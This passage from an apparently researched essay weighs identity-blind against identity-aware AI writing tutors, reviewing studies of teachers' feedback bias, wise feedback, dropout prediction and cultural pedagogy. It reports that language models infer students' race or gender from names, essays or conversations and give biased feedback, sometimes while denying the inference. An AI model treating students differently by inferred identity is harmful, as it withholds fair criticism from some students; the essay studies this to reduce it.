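4. A tutor that does not know the student's race cannot make them, so it is safer not to tell it.

The conclusion needs a qualification because a model may infer race from a proxy. Psychologists have tested the premises, which are claims about people.

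#### More praise and less criticism

Harber (1998), in *Feedback to Minorities*, asked White undergraduates to comment on an essay by a fellow student. They were less critical when they believed the writer was Black. The difference appeared in comments on content but not on mechanics such as grammar, and a second study had the same result. Harber suggested a social motive. White critics may worry that criticizing an argument will look prejudiced, because whether an argument is weak is partly a matter of opinion in a way that a spelling mistake is not.

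Harber, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*, repeated the experiment with working teachers. The 113 teachers were all White and came from two school districts around New York, according to Rutgers' press release about the study, *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* They commented on a deliberately poor essay and expected the student to read their comments. Teachers who thought the writer was Latino gave more praise and less criticism than those who thought the writer was White. Teachers who thought the writer was Black did so only if they lacked support from colleagues and school administrators.

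*The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment by a team that included Harber, again using a poor essay. White undergraduates gave the writer more encouragement to take up a career in writing when they thought the writer was Black than when they thought the writer was White.

Harber's early studies combined praise and criticism in a single score, so they could not separate positive feedback bias from feedback withholding. Croft's 2011 thesis, *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, which preceded a 2012 article by Croft and Toni Schmader, measured praise and criticism separately. Students at the University of British Columbia read essays they believed were by high school students and highlighted good passages in yellow and passages that needed improvement in blue. Croft then measured the length of the highlighting.

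In the second of Croft's two studies, 62 students, most of them Asian, highlighted 46.5 cm of weak writing for a White author and 35.0 cm, a quarter less, for a Black author. The amount of yellow highlighting did not differ reliably, nor did the scores out of 100. The Black author would have received about the same mark as the White author, but with fewer indications of how to improve the writing.

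The first study, with 52 White students and an Aboriginal Canadian author, found no overall difference. In both studies, withholding was greatest among students who said they tried to avoid prejudice because of what other people would think rather than their own values. This fits Harber's social explanation. A general wish to protect minority students, which Croft also measured, did not predict withholding.

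In Croft's studies, the experimenter gave participants a profile of each essay's writer. In the first study, the experimenter also explained that teachers often tailor feedback to students' individual needs. In the second, the instructions told participants to consider the profiles. Nobody told participants how to use the profiles, so any tailoring was unwritten variation by people rather than by a model. This procedure may have produced a larger effect than a name at the top of an essay would.

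#### Can kind feedback do harm?

*It's ok* (Rattan, Good and Dweck, 2012) examines feedback that comforts students who struggle in mathematics, such as "not everyone can be good at math." Instructors who believed that mathematical ability is fixed were quicker to judge a student to have low ability and more likely to comfort the student about it. In a further study, students read a professor's feedback, which emphasized comfort, strategies for improving, or neither. Those who read the comforting version thought the professor expected less of them, and they reported lower motivation and lower expectations for their own results.

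The neutral version also assured students that the professor cared about them (*Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck*), so a lack of warmth in the other messages is unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers varied the wording of the feedback, not the student's race. Their result supports the claim that kind comments can discourage students, but it is not evidence that knowing a student's race leads teachers to write such comments. The result also doesn't mean that criticism has to be cold. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested seventh-graders' responses to wise feedback, which is a way to make criticism easier to trust.

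#### Experiments that found little bias, or the opposite bias

The results for mathematics are mixed. In *Same Idea, Shifting Standards*, Garcia Coppersmith, Kleen and colleagues (2024) showed 312 American teachers six short animated lessons in which most of the class was Black, Latino or White. The mathematics was the same in every version. The teachers recorded what they would say next, then rated the student's thinking.

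Neither their ratings nor how much they built on the student's idea differed by the race of the class. Teachers who saw a Black class gave somewhat more specific praise and more often planned a next step that left the reasoning to students. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation, and neither was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the teachers' backgrounds. The study had at best an even chance of detecting effects of the size it found, so its null results are weak evidence that no bias exists.

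The clearest effect was that teachers who had seen a Black or Latino class thought the problems would be harder, by 0.11 and 0.14 points respectively on a five-point scale. Seeing the class seems to have changed their judgement even though the question was about "the typical 4th grader in the U.S.", not the class in the animation.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues suggest that bias may appear in some decisions and not in others. Copur-Gencturk and colleagues found in 2019 that teachers judged the correctness of answers fairly but rated Black and Hispanic girls lowest in ability when an answer was only partly right. In 2023 the same group found no racial bias on average. Pollard found in 2022 that a student's race did not affect grades or feedback in mathematics, but that teachers chose lower-quality materials and more remedial work for Black students. An audit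 of a tutor's comments alone would miss such a difference in the work it assigns.

The newest of these experiments, *Written Feedback as a Window into Teachers' Mindset Beliefs in Elementary Mathematics*, was on a conference programme in April 2026. It analysed 541 teachers' written comments on mathematics work that came with a photograph of the student. Few comments to any group of students implied that ability is fixed, but Black girls received the fewest comments implying that ability can grow and the largest number of neutral comments. The differences were subtle, and they disadvantaged Black girls but not Black boys.

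Bias against minority students is also common when the student will not see the judgement. In an experiment described by Education Next (2022), David Quinn asked teachers to assess a second-grader's account of a weekend. The versions differed only in whether they mentioned "Dashawn" or "Connor". Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues list Quinn's work among the studies in which grading favoured the dominant group. In a German experiment, trainee teachers gave lower grades to a student with a Turkish background even though they found the same number of errors.

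Nishen and Kessels (2022), in *Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students' essays*, tested whether people are harsher in private than to a student's face. Half of the 132 German trainee teachers in the study wrote their impressions for the student, and half wrote them for the researchers only. The trainees were kinder when they wrote to the student, but this difference was no larger for a student with a Turkish background. They rated that student's essay more favourably in both conditions, so worry about the student's reaction cannot fully explain the leniency.

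#### From teachers to models

A critic can fairly reply that not everyone is biased, that bias does not always run in the same direction, and that its cause can sometimes be removed. Teachers with supportive colleagues, for example, did not inflate their feedback to Black students. If better working conditions can fix the problem in people, better instructions might fix it in a model, and the tutor could still be given information about the student's identity.

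But inconsistent bias is also a reason to keep a tutor identity-blind. A developer who knew that a model always left out a quarter of its criticism for Black students could instruct it to put that quarter back. No single instruction like this can correct a bias that depends on the subject, the student's gender and whether the task is to comment or to choose the next problem. Withholding the identity label works in all these cases, to the extent that the model cannot infer it.

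The human experiments are weaker evidence about why models do this. A model has no reputation to protect in front of a student. It may have learned the habits of people who do, from its training text or from people's ratings of its answers, but none of these studies tested that. The patterns also differ, since the models that Tan and colleagues tested seemed to hold back on grammar too, which Harber's undergraduates did not. Direct tests are better evidence about models. The human studies are still a reason to take the harm seriously, and a reason for schools not to assume that a teacher's comments would be fairer.

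### What can a tutor do with a demographic fact?

The last argument is practical, and does not depend on whether anyone is biased:

1. A fact about a student is useful to a tutor only if it helps the tutor decide what to teach or how.
2. Race and gender do not identify anything to teach.
3. A direct measure of skill does.
4. So the tutor should use the measure and leave out race and gender.

Direct measures can improve tutoring, as Khan Academy found when it added recent right and wrong answers to the prompt. However, race and gender might still add information that these measures miss. Researchers have debated this for years in the related field of predicting which students will drop out, where they can count the wrong predictions.

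#### Do demographic variables improve predictions?

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, used the records of a large American public university to predict which new students would not return the following autumn. They trained one model with four protected attributes (gender, membership of an underrepresented minority, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need) and one without them. Both models used information such as earlier grades and first-term courses. The researchers trained the models on earlier students and tested them on those who entered in autumn 2018.

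| | Online, without attributes | Online, with attributes | On campus, without attributes | On campus, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students predicted correctly | 75.6% | 75.8% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Dropouts predicted correctly | 67.1% | 67.3% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Returning students predicted correctly | 82.3% | 82.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Even on their own, the four attributes predicted dropout poorly, with an adjusted R² of 0.006 (zero means no better than guessing from the overall dropout rate).

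Yu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that including the attributes is preferable, because it made the predictions slightly fairer. Among on-campus students, those who were the first in their family to attend college moved down the ranking of dropout risk by an average of 62 places out of about 14,000, while other students moved up by 27. Yu and colleagues call this a compensating effect, because the first group had been more likely to drop out.

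Whether it compensates anyone depends on how the university uses the ranking. If a high rank brings suspicion, students benefit from moving down. If a high rank leads to a call from an adviser, which is the purpose Yu and colleagues describe, the students who moved down are a little less likely to get help, even though their group drops out more.

Other studies have found that demographic variables improve predictions. Baker and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues in which models that used race predicted college grades substantially better. Baker and colleagues point out that Yu and colleagues had much more non-demographic information about each student, which may explain the difference. That would fit the arithmetic of the two letters, where group membership mattered less as other evidence accumulated.

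#### Accuracy is not the only test

Baker and colleagues conclude that schools should use demographic variables to check whether a model is fair, not to make predictions. One reason, as argued above, is that a school can act on a student's absences but cannot change the student's race. Worse, adding a demographic variable can reduce the weight a model gives to absences. Two students from equally disadvantaged backgrounds may be at risk for different reasons, such as caring for a relative or trouble in class, and a prediction based on background hides the difference.

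They also describe a model that predicted course grades more accurately when it included a demographic variable, which its developers later said was race. Among students with the same assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group got lower course grades. According to Baker and colleagues, the model had probably learned the instructors' bias. Telling those instructors that the students were "at risk" would have done little to help the students.

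#### Is leaving race out "colour-blind" racism?

Yu and colleagues write that deliberately excluding protected attributes can amount to a "colorblind" ideology, which critics regard as a form of racism because it preserves existing inequalities.

Baker and colleagues take the charge seriously and illustrate it with an example. A school suspends Black students more often than White students for the same behaviour. The head teacher uses a model that leaves out race and sees that students with many suspensions tend to drop out. The head may conclude that badly behaved students leave, and never ask who gets suspended or why.

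They reply that adding race to the prediction would not expose the unfair suspensions either. A head who sees race on a list of risk factors may blame the students' culture or families, which the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva also counts as a form of colour-blind racism. A separate analysis of suspensions by race would reveal the problem much more directly. So a school can leave race out of each student's prediction and still study race closely. This answers the charge only if someone does the study, so a company that withholds race from its tutor and never compares the results for different groups cannot use this defence.

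#### From predictions to comments

The case for direct measures is stronger in tutoring than in dropout prediction, because a dropout model must predict a year ahead from a few records, while a tutor has the student's letter and can ask another question. The danger that a label will displace better evidence also seems greater in tutoring, given how often the label outweighed the essay in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

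The proposal to use demographic data only for checking applies well to tutoring in principle, since a developer can use students' identities in tests and keep those identities out of the tutor's prompt. But checking a tutor is harder than checking a dropout model, because each dropout prediction eventually proves right or wrong, while there is no single correct comment on a letter about community service.

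For tutoring, the argument supports blindness to race and gender but not to language needs or disability, which a tutor can act on. Baker and colleagues point out that a school cannot change a student's home language but works to change English-learner status by teaching English. They would prefer a continuous measure of fluency to a yes-or-no label, and a tutor could adapt its teaching to that measure. It could adapt just as readily to a student's use of a screen reader.

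They also allow an exception where the stakes are low and the student makes the final choice. For example, an adaptive program might use demographic information to rank maths problems with different stories, then let the student pick one. Even then, they warn that if the program puts football problems first for boys because boys choose them slightly more often, boys will choose them more often still, and the program will count the effect of its own ranking as evidence of a preference.

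The easiest premise to challenge is that knowing a student's race and gender does not help a tutor decide how to teach. Croft cites research in which minority students suspected, before receiving any feedback, that it would reflect their group and not their work. A student with that suspicion may discount fair criticism, and the tutor could not tell why from a record of right and wrong answers.

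## What are the arguments for an identity-aware tutor?

The best evidence for an identity-aware tutor comes from psychology experiments that tested ways of wording criticism for students who expect bias. Critics of identity-blind tutoring also argue that it applies one group's norms to everyone and wastes what students already know from their own cultures.

### A blind tutor still applies somebody's norms

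Suppose the letter about community service contains the sentence "My brother be helping at the food bank." In African American English, "be" here means that the brother helps there regularly. A tutor that treats it as a mistake will probably suggest "is helping", which changes the meaning to say that he is helping there now, and the student learns only that the original sentence was wrong.

Critics of blindness generalise from cases like this:

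1. Every comment on a piece of writing applies some norm of good language or suitable content.
2. A tutor with no instructions about norms will mostly apply the ones that dominate its training text.
3. Those norms are closer to the speech and experience of some groups than of others.
4. So a tutor that ignores identity is not neutral. It makes some students adapt more than others and doesn't tell them so.

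Charles Taylor's essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) describes a similar charge, that political principles that are supposed to be blind to difference are really the habits of one dominant culture, whose members mistake them for universal rules.

The norms can concern content as well as grammar. Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education*, cite studies in which lesson plans from general AI tools often left out local culture and language. They also describe Ghana's science and mathematics curricula as modelled on Western ones, so a tutor that followed the official curriculum would have the same fault.

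But a norm can suit some students better than others and still be worth enforcing. Brian Barry argues in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that a rule with a legitimate purpose is not unfair merely because it burdens some people more than others. Using standard English in a letter to a principal has an obvious purpose. Lisa Delpit also argues in *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988) that Black children and poor children lose out when well-meaning teachers fail to teach them the conventions of people in power.

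This is a good reason to teach the standard form, but not to call the other form a mistake. A tutor could write:

> I understand from your sentence that your brother helps regularly. Your principal will probably expect standard English, where you would write "My brother regularly helps at the food bank."

That comment addresses Delpit's concern but weakens the case for telling the tutor the student's race. The tutor can recognise the construction from the sentence itself, and any student who wrote it should get the same explanation. The tutor needs knowledge of more than one dialect and an instruction to say which norm it is applying. To choose suitable content, it may also need to be told that the school is in northern Ghana, which is true of every student in the class.

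Somebody still has to notice which students are harmed. TeachingWorks, in *Providing feedback to students*, asks teachers to deliberately counter unfair patterns in the feedback that Black, Latino and Indigenous children receive. A teacher can hardly do that without paying attention to race. A developer, however, can compare thousands of comments, find that the tutor misreads this use of "be", and fix the error for everyone.

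### Culture as a resource for learning

Education researchers have developed three related accounts of how teaching should draw on students' cultures. Gloria Ladson-Billings, in *Toward a Theory of Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (1995), set three aims for culturally relevant teaching: students should succeed academically, remain at ease in their own culture, and learn to question social inequality. Geneva Gay's *Culturally Responsive Teaching* (2000) focuses more on method, with teachers using the knowledge, experiences and habits of students from different ethnic groups as a starting point for lessons. Django Paris argued in *Culturally Sustaining Pedagogy* (2012) that students can lose some of their own culture even when teaching is relevant or responsive to it. Culturally sustaining teaching helps them keep their languages and practices while they gain access to the dominant ones.

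For the sentence about the food bank, a teacher who followed Gay would use the student's command of one dialect to explain the other. A teacher who followed Ladson-Billings would also discuss why principals expect standard English. One who followed Paris might suggest keeping "be helping" in the letter as a quotation from a neighbour.

The argument for giving a tutor this kind of information is about learning, not fairness:

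1. Students learn a new idea more easily if they can connect it with something they already know.
2. What they already know depends partly on the culture they grew up in.
3. Standard teaching material makes these connections mainly for students from the dominant culture.
4. So a tutor that knows a student's culture can make connections that a blind tutor would miss.

#### What happened in schools

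The best-known causal evidence comes from *The Causal Effects of Cultural Relevance* (2017), Thomas Dee and Emily Penner's study of a year-long ethnic studies course in San Francisco. Some high schools automatically enrolled ninth-graders whose average grade the year before was below 2.0 on a four-point scale, but let them opt out. Students with averages of 1.9 and 2.1 are much alike, so a sudden jump in later results at the 2.0 line probably comes from the course. This method is called regression discontinuity.

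The course raised attendance by an estimated 21 percentage points and average grades by 1.4 points, roughly the difference between a C-minus and a B. In a 2021 follow-up with Sade Bonilla, Dee and Penner also found higher rates of graduation and college enrolment. But the estimates apply only to students near the cutoff in a handful of schools, and they don't separate the effect of the course's content from that of its teachers' skill. Such large effects from one course are also a reason to repeat the study elsewhere.

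Ellen Kisker, Jerry Lipka and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary lessons in *The Potential of a Culturally Based Supplemental Mathematics Curriculum* (2012). The mathematics units were developed through long collaboration with elders and teachers of the Yup'ik, an Alaska Native people, and one was based on berry picking. In a randomised trial across diverse Alaskan schools, second-graders who used the units did better in mathematics than those who used the usual curriculum.

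In both programmes, every student in a class got the same lesson. The results support including neglected cultures in teaching material, but they are much weaker evidence for a tutor that gives berry-picking problems only to students recorded as "Alaska Native".

#### What happens when a model adapts the material

The main danger of such a tutor is that it will stereotype students. The Yup'ik units took years of work with people who lived in the culture. A model that has only the label "Hispanic" and an instruction to be culturally responsive must rely on whatever its training text associates with that label, such as the "family responsibilities" that GPT-4o suggested to one writer. Even an association that is accurate for the group in general will be wrong for many of its members; a Yup'ik child in Anchorage, for example, may never have picked berries.

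Nyaaba and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT that prompts the teacher for local languages, practices and examples before it writes a lesson plan. Four Ghanaian specialists, in mathematics, science, creative arts and computing, each chose a standard national lesson plan and used the tool to produce a matching one. They scored both plans from 0 to 3 on 25 criteria, such as avoiding stereotypes and using local analogies.

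The specialists rated the AI plans more culturally grounded and more engaging than the national ones. The AI plans scored highest on teacher agency, which includes how easily a teacher can adapt a plan, and lowest on cultural representation. Their references to local languages, histories and identities were often superficial, especially in mathematics and computing. So the objection has some support even where an expert supplied the details.

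The design of the comparison also favoured the tool. The specialists knew which plan was which because they had prompted the AI themselves, and the scoring rewarded the qualities the tool was built to add. No student took any of the lessons.

Other proposals would have the tutor infer the student's culture itself. Sun, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Agents for Culturally Diverse Online Higher Education Environments*, suggest tutors on screens or in robots that store a student's cultural background and adapt their examples, gestures and eye contact to it. They point out that eye contact shows attention in some cultures and seems intrusive in others. But a student from a country where it often seems intrusive may still like it. Sun and colleagues also report no results on learning.

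A defender of culturally responsive teaching can accept all this, because good teachers also learn about a student's culture by asking or listening rather than guessing from a label. If the eighth-grader writes about translating for a grandmother at the clinic, the tutor can ask whether that experience would support the argument about community service. The tutor can do this from the letter alone, without knowing the student's ethnicity. However, students who never mention anything personal get fewer connections to their own experience, at least until the tutor asks.

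### The same criticism can mean different things

The remaining argument depends less on what the tutor knows about a culture than on what the student thinks of the tutor:

1. Criticism helps only if the student believes it and acts on it.
2. A student who has reason to expect bias can take criticism as a judgement about their group, while another student takes the same words as help.
3. Equal regard requires that both students can tell the criticism is meant to help.
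4. So equal regard may require different wording.

The expectation of bias is not paranoia, since teachers in some experiments did grade minority students' work more harshly.

Wise feedback is meant to remove the ambiguity. The term comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who called people "wise" if they see the full humanity of someone others stigmatise.

#### The laboratory experiments

Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross introduced the method in *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999). College students wrote an essay and then received feedback from a White critic. Some got criticism alone, some got praise first, and others got the criticism with a statement of high standards and an assurance that they could meet them.

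According to the abstract quoted in *Wise feedback*, an online guide to the research, Black students who got only criticism saw more bias in the critic and felt less motivated than White students did. Black students who got wise feedback responded as positively as White students, while praise worked less well than wise feedback.

Both parts of the message seem necessary. Yeager and colleagues describe a second experiment in which high standards without the assurance did not have the same effect on minority students' motivation. In a third, from Cohen's earlier work, telling students they could "do better" without mentioning high standards also failed. High standards alone leave a student afraid of confirming the stereotype by falling short, while the assurance alone might mean only that a terrible essay could become a mediocre one.

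These studies measured what students at selective colleges said about their motivation. They didn't show that anyone's writing improved.

#### Three experiments in schools

Yeager and colleagues took the method into classrooms. In their first experiment, White teachers commented as usual on essays about a personal hero by 22 Black and 22 White seventh-graders, making about eight corrections per essay. The researchers then attached one of two notes to each essay, in the teacher's handwriting. The wise note said the teacher had written the comments because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach ..." The control note said the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper." The teachers did not know which students got which note.

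A second experiment repeated this with 44 new students, who were required to revise their essays, although nine did not. The third involved 76 older students at a New York high school with many low-income families. Some of them read statements, supposedly by older students, saying that teachers criticise work because they believe in the writer. This experiment did not alter the teachers' comments.

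The table shows the main results, adjusted for differences such as earlier marks.

| Experiment | Outcome | Black students, control | Black students, wise | White students, control | White students, wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Revised the essay | 17% | 71% | 62% | 87% |
| Second | Revised essay's score out of 15 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| Third | End-of-semester grade out of 100 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

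The effect was statistically significant for Black students and not for White students in all three. But that doesn't establish that it was larger for Black students, and a direct test of the difference was not significant for any outcome in the table. The difference was significant for one other outcome in the third experiment, the share of courses in which students got a D or lower. That share fell from 43% to 23% for Black students and barely changed for White students.

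The revision figures also come from very few students. Before adjustment, 7 of 11 Black students revised with the wise note and 3 of 11 without it. Among White students, 9 of 11 revised with the note and 7 of 11 without it. By an exact test on these raw counts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one among Black students about one time in five. Yeager and colleagues got a significant result (p = 0.045) after adjusting for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft. They also calculated that, even if the effects were as large as they appeared, the chance of finding all three significant was only about 35%. Getting all three was therefore somewhat lucky, and the true effects may well be smaller.

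Trust seems to matter more than race. Before the first two experiments, students rated how fairly their school treated them and their racial group. In the second experiment, Black students with low trust scored an estimated 10.9 with the wise note and 6.9 without it. Black students with high trust scored an estimated 11.9 with the note and 12.1 without it. The comparison includes fewer than twenty Black students, but it fits the theory that the note works by removing suspicion, which students who already trust the teacher don't have.

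#### Attempts to repeat and spread the method

*Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, a 2024 study, tested the method with 94 American undergraduates and did not reproduce the earlier results. Trust in the instructor and the university was high from the start and stayed high in both groups. The students may have had too little distrust for the message to reduce, or the original effects may have been partly due to chance. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not include a group of students with low trust.

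Teaching the method to teachers has proved difficult. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, evaluated an online course from Stanford University and the non-profit Leading Educators. They emailed more than 900 teachers, of whom 36 completed an application and 23 finished the course in return for a $200 gift card. The teachers' confidence that they could criticise students without discouraging them rose from 3.7 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. The evaluation had no control group and did not measure whether students learned more.

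Two earlier randomised trials did measure students' exam scores. They tested a shorter version of the training on teachers of Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level courses in high school. Neither found an overall effect, though the pandemic disrupted the exams in the second trial.

Many teachers in the early trials had not learned to write the message. Only 20% of those who finished the first version of the training wrote a note that explained the criticism, stated high standards and assured the student of success. The figure rose to 39% and then 55% as the designers improved the training. Teachers often wrote plain encouragement such as "I know you can do it!", which lets a student think the teacher expects very little.

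#### An instruction that partly backfired

The largest study is also the most useful for anyone writing a system prompt. The blog post *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) describes an experiment by Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian with 963 American teachers. The teachers all commented on the same mathematics work, shown next to a photograph of a student whose race and gender varied. Half were also instructed to emphasise their high standards and make clear that the student could meet them.

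| Feedback that contained | Usual instructions | High-standards instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both a strength and a weakness of the work | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| A positive remark about mathematical ability | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| A negative remark about mathematical ability | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| A negative remark about effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The comments became more specific about the work, as the researchers had hoped. But an instruction to express confidence in students made negative remarks about their ability roughly five times as common. Teachers did not get better at judging whether the mathematics was right or at tailoring their suggestions to the student.

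Negative remarks about ability increased for both Black and White girls. Negative remarks about effort increased significantly for every group except White boys. Evaristo (2026), in the University of Southern California's announcement *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations*, calls the race and gender differences small. The remarks were rare, so a significant increase in one group but not another may also be partly due to chance. Nobody measured how students would have responded to the comments.

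A developer who adds "communicate high standards" to a system prompt gives the model much the same instruction. One model may respond with good comments and another with remarks about effort. Yeager and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying the exact words of the note.

### A wise comment can go to everyone

The note in Yeager's experiments didn't mention race, so a tutor could give it to any student without knowing the student's race. Researchers found the benefit by paying close attention to identity, but a developer could deliver it with an identity-blind rule. Whenever the tutor made substantive criticisms of a draft, it would explain that the standard is high and why the student can reach it.

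Race would be a poor way to choose the recipients. In the second experiment, 27% of the Black students and 5% of the White students disagreed, on average, with statements that their school was fair. These were about six students and one student, so the percentages are rough. At those rates, in a school with 100 students of each race, a tutor that gave the message only to Black students would miss five mistrustful White students and give it to 73 Black students who didn't need it. It would also treat students differently by race, which could make them suspicious if they compared comments.

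Giving every student the message is the better rule if it does little harm to those who don't need it, and the evidence on that is mostly reassuring. White students did slightly better with the wise message on all the outcomes in the table, and in the second experiment they made significantly more of the corrections their teachers had suggested. *Using Wise Feedback*, a guide from James Madison University (2025), recommends wise feedback to teachers in general.

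There are also hints that the message may harm some students. In both of the first two experiments, Black students who already trusted their school had slightly lower trust at the end of the year if they had received the wise note than if they had not. In the third, White students who read the statements about criticism were somewhat less likely to think that a critical teacher believed in them. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they may be due to chance, but they are a reason to test the message on students who seem not to need it.

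Giving the note to everyone also goes beyond what Yeager and colleagues tested. They gave it only to students with B and C averages, because they feared that an A student with a strong draft would find it odd and a failing student would find it insincere.

A language model has a bigger problem with sincerity, since it may never have seen the student's work before. "I know that you can reach them" is hard to believe from a tutor that has read two sentences. The model could point to something in the draft instead:

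> A letter like this should be able to change a principal's mind, so I'm holding it to that standard. Your clear position is a good base for a stronger argument. You say that students who do service get better grades. What have you seen that makes you think so?

No experiment has tested this wording. In all the studies described here, the criticism appeared to come from a person, and students may suspect software of different faults. Some may think a machine cannot be prejudiced, and others may have read that it can. The criticism itself also has to be good. Yeager and colleagues warn that the message would probably be counterproductive where feedback is poor or bias is widespread, because it would encourage students to trust comments that don't deserve trust.

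Repetition could also spoil the effect. Kalkstein and colleagues cite evidence that a single wise message early in the school year can sustain trust, so a tutor might explain its standards only once.

The rule should not become a general instruction to be comforting. Ramirez (2026) found in *What Students Want to Hear After Failure* that college students rated affirming messages after a bad exam as the most effective and advice about solutions as the least. These ratings measured preference, not learning. A company that trained a tutor on students' ratings might therefore get more comfort and less advice. Pedro's earlier post *Low expectations don’t always sound like low expectations* (2026) discusses a review by Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, who argue that praise, help and consolation can all unintentionally signal low expectations.

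### What cannot go to everyone

Some help is useful only to certain students. For example, a note that compares "I" with the Spanish "yo" helps students who speak Spanish but wastes other students' time. To decide whether to include the note, the tutor needs to know whether the student speaks Spanish. Knowing that the student is Hispanic isn't enough, because many Hispanic students in the United States speak little Spanish.

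A tutor can use some cultural examples with every student. A whole class can do the berry-picking problems, as in Alaska, and a tutor can draw on a different culture each week. It cannot give everyone an example from their own life, but it can follow the same rule for everyone by building on whatever experiences students choose to mention. Its comments will then differ from student to student even though nobody has given it an identity label. If a student writes about being deaf, or about wearing a hijab on the football team, that experience is part of the work, and a tutor that refused to discuss it in order to stay identity-blind would give a worse comment.

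The hardest case is the benefit of having a teacher like oneself. *Both/And* (2025), a study of students who share a race, ethnicity or language with their teachers, notes that students from minority groups do better with a teacher of the same background, and that researchers have proposed many explanations. If these teachers help by expecting more, a tutor can set higher expectations for everybody. If a shared language helps, the tutor can explain things in that language to anyone who wants it. But if students gain from seeing someone like themselves succeed, no instruction will reproduce the effect, because a model is not such a person and writing "girls like us" would be a pretense.

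## Can a language model be kept from knowing or using a student's identity?

A developer probably can't keep a model from ever knowing a student's identity, because the student's own writing can reveal it. Keeping the model from using that knowledge looks more achievable, but most of the evidence comes from tasks much simpler than tutoring. A developer can withhold the identity label, tell the model to ignore it, or pass the work to a fresh copy of the model that never saw the label. Other methods remove the concept of that identity from the model's internal calculations or train the model to respond as if the label were absent. Withholding the label seems to be the only method with a published test on tutoring. Researchers have tested the others on hiring and loan decisions, ratings of teachers' lessons, and the classification of short texts.

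### Withholding the label

A tutor that never receives the school's record may still receive the student's name. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models on the names of 10,000 registered voters in Florida, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. From the full name alone, Gemini 3 Flash matched the race the voter had reported 82.8% of the time, and GPT-4o 78.2%. The standard statistical method, which uses the surname and the county, reached 68.2%, and random guessing would reach 25%. First names helped a lot, since Gemini's accuracy fell to 69.7% with the surname alone.

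These models were instructed to guess, unlike a tutor. But names alone changed the tutoring in Zhao and colleagues' tests and, less consistently, the comments on essays in Tan and colleagues' tests. A developer can easily keep the name from the model by having the software add "Dear Juan" after the model has written the comment.

The essay is harder to withhold. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a 2019 language model, to predict students' backgrounds from their essays. They used about 25,000 essays that American students in grades 6 to 12 wrote for 15 assignments. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when predictions are no better than chance and 1 when they are perfect.

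How much an essay revealed about its writer depended heavily on the assignment. For eighth-graders' essays about community service, kappa was 0.23 for gender, 0.11 for whether the student was Black, and zero for English-learner status. For high-school essays about distance learning, it was 0.77 for English-learner status.

The kappa of zero offers limited reassurance that a model can't identify English learners from their essays. Only 8.6% of the writers were English learners, so a classifier that always predicts "no" would be right more than 90% of the time and still get a kappa of zero. XLNet also had only 608 community-service essays to learn from. Current models have been trained on far more text and can probably infer more about a writer's identity.

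Kwako and Ormerod also examined a version of XLNet that they had trained only to score essays. They fitted a simple classifier to the numbers the model computes just before it gives a score. For the distance-learning essays, these numbers predicted English-learner status almost as well as the text did, with a kappa of 0.75. The model therefore contained information about the students' status, but Kwako and Ormerod could not tell whether it used this information in scoring. Among students with the same human score, the model scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students, which slightly widened the gap between the two groups.

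A conversation can reveal, or appear to reveal, more about a student's identity than a single essay. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated users who never stated their race or gender but asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with some group. For example, a user might say that miso soup was a favourite food. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's group from a model's internal numbers. In conversations with Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after six rounds of neutral topics. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

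Asking the models what they had inferred would not have revealed this. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had talked about stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A school that tests a tutor by asking it to state a student's race could therefore be reassured by a refusal even though the model has already inferred one.

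Most students would not make six stereotyped remarks in a row while working on an essay. But cues within the work can be enough to affect feedback, even when the model isn't given the student's record. Du and colleagues found that essays with cues associated with girls received more personal and emotional comments, with more exclamations, while essays with cues associated with boys received more abstract and academic ones.

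### Telling the model to ignore it

If the model will see or infer a student's race anyway, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the system prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested several such sentences on 65 scenarios. Each scenario asks for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" is always the better outcome for that person. The researchers varied the person's gender (two options) and race (four options), which produced 520 versions. They also wrote a blind version of each scenario, which left out race and referred to the person as "they".

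They measured the answers in logits, which are units of log-odds:

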